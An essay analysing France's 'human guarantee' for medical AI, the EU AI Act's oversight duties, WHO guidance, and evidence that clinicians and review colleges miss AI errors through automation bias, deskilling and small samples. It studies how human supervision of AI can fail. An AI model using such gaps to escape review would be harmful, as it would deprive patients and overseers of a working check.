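The AI Act gets closer to this kind of supervision. It divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A deployer can be a hospital or a doctor in private practice.

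Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

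Article 26, which was Article 29 in the European Commission's 2021 draft, sets out the duties of deployers, such as hospitals. A hospital must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system, suspend use if it finds a serious risk, and report serious incidents. It must also keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months.

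HAS (2025) tells French hospitals that medical devices running on AI count as high-risk. Strictly, only those that an outside body must assess before sale do, but that includes most diagnostic software.

The Act and the human guarantee both require supervision after a tool enters use. Gruson's principle goes further in one respect: Article 14 covers whether a person can overrule the system, while a college checks what happened when people had that chance. The Act does not give patients a role in this supervision or require anyone to re-examine old files. A hospital could meet its duty to monitor by setting up a college or by giving the job to one trained radiologist.

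The EU AI Act requires deployers to tell people when high-risk AI helps to make decisions about them, but only for a list of uses that leaves out most medical devices. In French law, Article L. 4001-3 covers these devices directly, even without the word "beforehand".

Most of this does not yet apply in hospitals. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses the Act lists by name, including the triage of emergency patients. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own European safety rules, such as medical devices, and applies to both Article 14 and Article 26. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly,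 so some diagnostic tools could remain in use for years without having to comply.

A proposal the Commission made in December 2025 could matter more than the delay. It would move medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk duties no longer apply directly, and the EU would instead introduce any such requirements through its medical device legislation. If the EU adopts the proposal, Articles 14 and 26 may never apply in their present form to most diagnostic software.

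### The WHO's "human warranty"

The WHO published *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* on 28 June 2021, the day before French deputies adopted their law without the phrase "human guarantee". The guidance uses the phrase in its principle on responsibility and accountability, where the English text has "human warranty".

The WHO guidance defines the human guarantee as evaluation by patients and clinicians while AI tools are being developed and used. It calls for regulators to apply their principles upstream and downstream of the algorithm by establishing points of human supervision. Professionals, patients and designers discuss where supervision is critical. The aim is to keep the algorithm medically effective, open to questioning and ethically responsible as it develops.

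This is almost all of Gruson's principle, including the critical points, the same three groups of people and the distinction between upstream and downstream that he explained to deputies in 2019. Governments are free to ignore the guidance, which does not prescribe a college.

Gruson appears to have been an observer in the WHO expert group, not one of its experts. Observers can suggest ideas and wording but do not decide what the group adopts.

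### How much influence did Gruson have?

Gruson told deputies in September 2019 that the European Commission, and now the WHO, had taken up the human guarantee. The WHO had only a working group then, and its guidance was almost two years away. He was later proved right about the WHO, but his claim about the Commission is much harder to support.

Besides the 2019 hearing, Gruson spoke to an earlier parliamentary mission on bioethics with two other members of Ethik-IA, Judith Mehl and Domitille Bordet, according to the Assemblée nationale record. He also helped to lead the working group behind the CCNE's opinion, and in 2019 he said that the bill carried out the CCNE's recommendations fairly directly. This suggests that the human guarantee plausibly passed from Ethik-IA to the CCNE and then into the government's bill.

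But Gruson's influence on the article is not proven. Berta's three amendments do not mention Gruson, Ethik-IA or the CCNE, and neither does the rapporteurs' 2021 chapter on the article. Chiche and colleagues did cite the CCNE, along with the CNIL, the national rights ombudsman and a report by the deputy Jean-Louis Touraine, but their amendment failed. Milon's amendment used Gruson's exact phrase, which was no longer in the text four months later. The phrase could have come from Gruson, the CCNE or someone else who had adopted it, but Milon's arguments were closer to those of a manufacturer.

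The idea that machines should not make decisions without human involvement is also much older than Ethik-IA. France's 1978 data protection law already restricted decisions based solely on automated profiling. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, a year before Gruson founded Ethik-IA. In December 2017 the CNIL published a report on algorithms titled "How can humans keep the upper hand?"

The AI Act more likely drew on the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group appointed by the Commission published in April 2019. The guidelines list human agency and oversight first among seven requirements and describe several degrees of oversight, from a person who can intervene in every decision to one who decides when to use the system at all. The Act's recitals refer to these guidelines, and Gruson was not a member of the group. The Act's wording also supports this explanation, since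 the CCNE and CNPEN chose *contrôle humain* over *garantie humaine* in 2022 to match the draft Act. Gruson can fairly say that the Act is compatible with his principle, but saying that the Act recognises the principle suggests that it was borrowed from him, and there is no evidence of that.

The case for Gruson's influence is strongest at the WHO. Its term, "human warranty", is odd in English and reads like a translation of *garantie humaine*. Its definition follows his closely, and he seems to have been present while the expert group worked. The experts may instead have taken the idea from the CCNE's opinion, which he also helped to write.

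## Does human review catch the errors of medical AI?

Doctors who check each AI result catch some of the errors, but in experiments they accept many wrong answers, sometimes when they would have done better without the AI. No comparable experiments have tested human guarantee colleges, which re-examine a selection of files months later. Their success depends largely on which files they read and whether members form their own view before seeing the AI's answer.

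### Approving a wrong answer

Gruson's *presse-bouton* doctor is an extreme case of automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's answer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, aviation researchers first described the bias, and medical researchers later found it among users of decision-support software.

An experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023 provides the clearest measurement. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. With each image they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had actually chosen themselves. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would trust the system, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

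| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group erred on more than half of the images that came with bad advice. Hospitals would probably see somewhat different figures, because few would keep a product that was wrong 12 times in 40, and readers who rarely meet an error may trust the software more than these readers did. The study also compared good advice with bad, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done with none.

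*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that also measured unaided performance. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (the figure probably refers to the odds), while wrong advice made accuracy significantly lower than it was without help. According to the review, junior and non-specialist staff agree with wrong advice more often, and people defer more when the advice is harder to verify. This complicates Gruson's plan to concentrate supervision at critical points, since some points are critical precisely because the output there is hard to check.

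In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors diagnosed rare blood diseases, saw a language model's answer and tried again. When that answer was biased, their second diagnosis was often no better than the first, and sometimes worse. Seeing the model's reasoning before a third attempt did not help. The odds ratio is about 46, but its confidence interval runs from 6 to nearly 5,900, so the size of the effect is almost unknown. Yet the doctors tended to rate the biased answers as neutral or poor, so they apparently sensed a problem but could not correct it.

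All this evidence concerns doctors approving one case at a time, and it is a strong argument against relying on their approval alone. High average accuracy can hide the errors they miss. Suppose a tool reads 10,000 X-rays and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. If doctors resisted bad advice as often as the radiologists in Dratsch's study did, inexperienced ones would correct about 20 of the 100 errors and very experienced ones about 45. If they also left the correct answers alone, overall accuracy would be above 99 per cent, and a manager could easily conclude that the checking worked.

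Gruson's best reply is the college itself, because it can find errors the treating doctor missed. But college members are open to the same bias. Asking them what they would have done without the AI is of little use if they have just read its answer. They need to see the image or file first and write down their own conclusion before looking at what the software proposed. Even then, someone has to decide who was right when their conclusion differs from the software's.

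### Doctors with AI, and AI alone

The radiologists in Dratsch's study also misrated about a fifth of the images that came with a *correct* suggestion. Human review can therefore add errors as well as remove them, and some evidence suggests it adds quite a few.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 with 50 doctors, 26 fully qualified and 24 in training. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use a language model along with their usual resources, and the other half had only their usual resources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that chance could explain. Although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, doctors gained almost nothing from having access to it.

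The model was GPT-4, which has long been surpassed by newer models that would probably do better on such cases. Written cases overstate a model's ability, though, because somebody has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts. Later experiments are also more favorable to doctors working with AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested giving doctors AI suggestions during spoken consultations. It cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance, and other work suggesting larger gains when doctors receive training in AI. It also reports a sign of overreliance.

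The trial raises a difficulty that Gruson's outline does not address. A college uses human judgement to assess the tool, but the tool may be better than the humans. If four specialists disagree with the software about a scan, the specialists may be wrong. Doctors make serious mistakes without AI. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable over half a million people a year in the United States. Where possible, a college should settle disagreements with a biopsy, a later scan or the course of the illness rather than with opinion. It could draw files that are a year old, so that the answer is known, but it would then discover faults a year late.

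Routine use of AI may also weaken the skills of the people who are supposed to check it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out polyps. It compares examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The study was observational and short, and differences between the patients could explain part of the fall. The result is still worrying because the doctors had continued to do some colonoscopies unaided after the software arrived, as the date of an examination decided whether they used it.

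Other evidence on skill is mostly opinion. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* reports a small set of trial interviews in which most participants did not fear losing their clinical autonomy, although loss of skill came up as a risk. French hospitals seem more worried. De Gusseme (2026), in *Les établissements sont aux prises avec le déploiement de l'intelligence artificielle*, reports that hospitals are trying to protect the knowledge and self-confidence of staff who sometimes see the AI as better than themselves.

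If doctors lost skill, both kinds of review would suffer. The doctor on duty would catch fewer errors, and so would a college, because it recruits its members from the same profession.

### What 30 files can reveal

If 1 per cent of a tool's outputs are wrong and a college draws 30 files at random for a meeting, the probability that none contains an error is 0.99^30, or about 74 per cent. Even if its members recognise every error, the college has only about a 26 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

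The chances improve over a year, but they fall again if the reviewers recognise only half of the errors in front of them:

| Files reviewed | Chance of finding an error if reviewers recognise all of them | If they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 14% |
| 80 | 55% | 33% |
| 120 | 70% | 45% |
| 180 | 84% | 59% |

If a tool makes errors in 1 per cent of files, a college with perfect reviewers needs to check about 300 files to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. Even then, it can learn very little about the tool from one error. A college that reviews 120 files in a year has a 66 per cent chance of finding no more than one error at that rate. If the rate doubles to 2 per cent, it still has a 31 per cent chance of finding no more than one, so it could easily miss the change.

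Random sampling on this scale cannot certify that a tool is safe. Sampling works much better when errors cluster in one group of patients and the college checks that group. For example, the fracture software mistakes children's growth cartilage for a break. If children make up 5 per cent of the X-rays, and the software is wrong on a fifth of theirs and on nobody else's, its overall error rate is 1 per cent. Thirty files drawn from all patients have the same 26 per cent chance as before of including an error. Thirty drawn only from children have a 99.9 per cent chance, for the same amount of work, but somebody must first suspect that the software makes errors on children.

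Files from adverse events can raise that suspicion, but the college cannot use them to measure how often the tool fails, since it picked them because something went wrong. They also leave out patients whose missed cancer another hospital finds, and any harm that staff do not connect with the software. If doctors record every case in which they overrule the AI, the college can also look for patterns there. But these records miss automation bias, where the doctor and the AI agree on the wrong answer, so the college still needs to review some files chosen at random.

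Some errors cannot be detected from the patient's file. In the February 2026 consultation draft of their joint guide, the HAS and the CNIL advise that nobody who was absent from a consultation, such as a medical secretary, should validate an AI-written report of it, because that person cannot spot what the AI has invented. The members of a college were absent too. If the software writes that a patient denied having chest pain, and nobody asked, the report will look normal to them three months later. They would need a recording or the patient's own account to find the error. A college also cannot sample a tool that the hospital does not know about, and De Gusseme lists such "shadow AI" among the things hospitals are struggling to control.

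Reviewers can recognise a wrong answer from an opaque system, but the opacity makes the next one harder to predict. A college that knows the software confuses cartilage with fractures can guess which other patients are at risk, whereas one that knows only that it failed on three wrists has to keep looking. Updates cause a more practical problem, because once a supplier replaces the model, the old files are a poor guide to the new version. The HAS and CNIL draft suggests wording for medical reports that gives the AI system's name and version, which would at least let a college avoid mixing versions in one sample.

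Human review takes considerable time, but a hospital could manage it for its riskiest tools. Doctors without AI in the 2024 trial took an average of 565 seconds per written case. At that pace, one reader would need nearly five hours for 30 files and about 19 hours for 120, before any discussion. Reviewing 120 files a year for each of 20 tools, with three people reading every file, would take more than 1,100 hours, much of it from the specialists the hospital can least spare.

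The HAS and the CNIL leave open in their draft how much review is enough. They ask who should supervise, with what qualifications, when, and whether supervisors should review all cases or a selection. They acknowledge that no standard exists yet.

### Who answers for a tool that nobody can explain?

At the 2019 hearing, Serge Uzan objected that doctors would have to answer for tools most of them could not explain. Better sampling cannot resolve that objection, and the law has not since relieved them of this responsibility. In their draft, HAS and CNIL tell hospitals to teach staff that a professional remains fully responsible for care given with AI assistance, and they advise professionals to check that their insurance covers such care.

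The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system may become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator may take the blame for a failure he had little control over, and so protect the technology and its makers. A doctor whose approval is a formality fits this description well.

French law and Article 14 of the EU AI Act both require designers to make their systems understandable, but explanations have so far been a disappointing remedy. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, visual or written reasons for an AI's answer do not consistently reduce automation bias and can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. The blood-disease study supports this. A plausible explanation can give a reviewer a reason to stop checking, though a developer or an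 auditor may still learn a lot from it.

A better reply to Uzan is that doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. They rely on trials that show how often a drug works and who should not take it. A college could give them some of the same information about software, for example by telling them not to trust it on children's wrists. That would give them a means of exercising their responsibility, but only for faults the college has found.

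In a 2022 legal study, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight expected of them, so the policies can lend legitimacy to faulty systems. Green proposes putting more of the burden on institutions by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm and show that its form of oversight works before adopting the system. He studied government rather than medicine, but a hospital could similarly test whether its doctors notice a tool's errors before relying on their approval.

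The doctors' union that attacked Health Hero in autumn 2026 had a more basic complaint, that doctors had too little time. Its press release, as reported by Gènéthique, denounces a model of "50 patients per hour", or "72 seconds per patient", in which the doctor becomes "a signature". Doctors using AI in the 2024 trial spent 519 seconds on each written case, about seven times as long, and still gained almost nothing from the AI. The union's figures describe one company, but if they are right, nobody should call this supervision. More explanation would not help a doctor who has no time to read it. An employer would probably do more good by limiting the number of cases per hour.

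Jean-Emmanuel Bibault, a cancer specialist who works on medical AI, rejects the idea more broadly. His first novel, *La Garantie Humaine*, is set in a society run by AI, and he says in What's Up Doc's *« La garantie humaine n'est pas la solution »* (2026) that the human guarantee is not the solution. The experiments give his view a good deal of support if the guarantee means that a doctor approves each result. His view is much less convincing if it means periodic review, which can reveal a pattern of errors that no single doctor would see. The guarantee may still be worth having alongside clinical trials and controls on the manufacturer, even if it is not enough on its own.

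### The answer from the HAS and the CNIL

The final guide appeared on 27 November 2026. According to Teston, its eleven sheets cover topics from a hospital's internal governance to the retirement of a system, including human supervision. Loupia (2026), in *La HAS et la CNIL listent les obligations des cabinets médicaux*, reports that doctors must check a tool's CE mark, train in its use and validate every decision they make with its help, which is the kind of case-by-case approval with the worst experimental results.

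In the February draft, the HAS and the CNIL conclude that the GDPR and the Public Health Code together forbid fully automated decisions about care. No French or European text expressly allows such decisions, and the two authorities consider a patient's consent generally unsuitable as a basis for them. They therefore recommend supervising every individual decision, and checking every result where the effect on the patient is serious, such as an invasive procedure. They reserve lighter, targeted supervision for non-clinical uses.

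This goes further than Gruson's principle. The draft acknowledges that some tools perform well enough for a screening programme to let the AI clear normal images alone, but treats such a programme as apparently illegal at present. The HAS and the CNIL want a democratic debate on whether to allow it, subject to limits on missed cases and continuing quality control. Whether the present rule harms some patients or protects them depends on whether the AI alone is more accurate than the AI with a tired doctor, which will differ from one tool and one disease to another.

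The draft does take automation bias seriously. It recommends that doctors compare the AI's opinion with their own reasoning, that hospitals guarantee their freedom to disagree, and that staff regularly analyse incidents and tighten supervision where errors recur. It also suggests that, where necessary, a hospital may ask doctors to record their reasons when they depart from the AI's result. A college would find these notes useful, but if doctors have to explain only their disagreements, busy ones have another reason to agree. Asking for a short reason in both cases, at least in a sample of files, would be fairer.

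The most promising recommendation is for training. The HAS and the CNIL advise hospitals to include exercises in which staff have to detect deliberate errors in the AI's output, and to assess the results before anyone uses the tool independently. For high-impact tools, a hospital could refuse authorisation to staff who fail. A college may read 120 files and encounter only one error, but in an afternoon of exercises a trainer can show a doctor 30 errors and count how many the doctor catches. That count will somewhat overstate how well doctors detect errors in ordinary work, because people in training expect errors.
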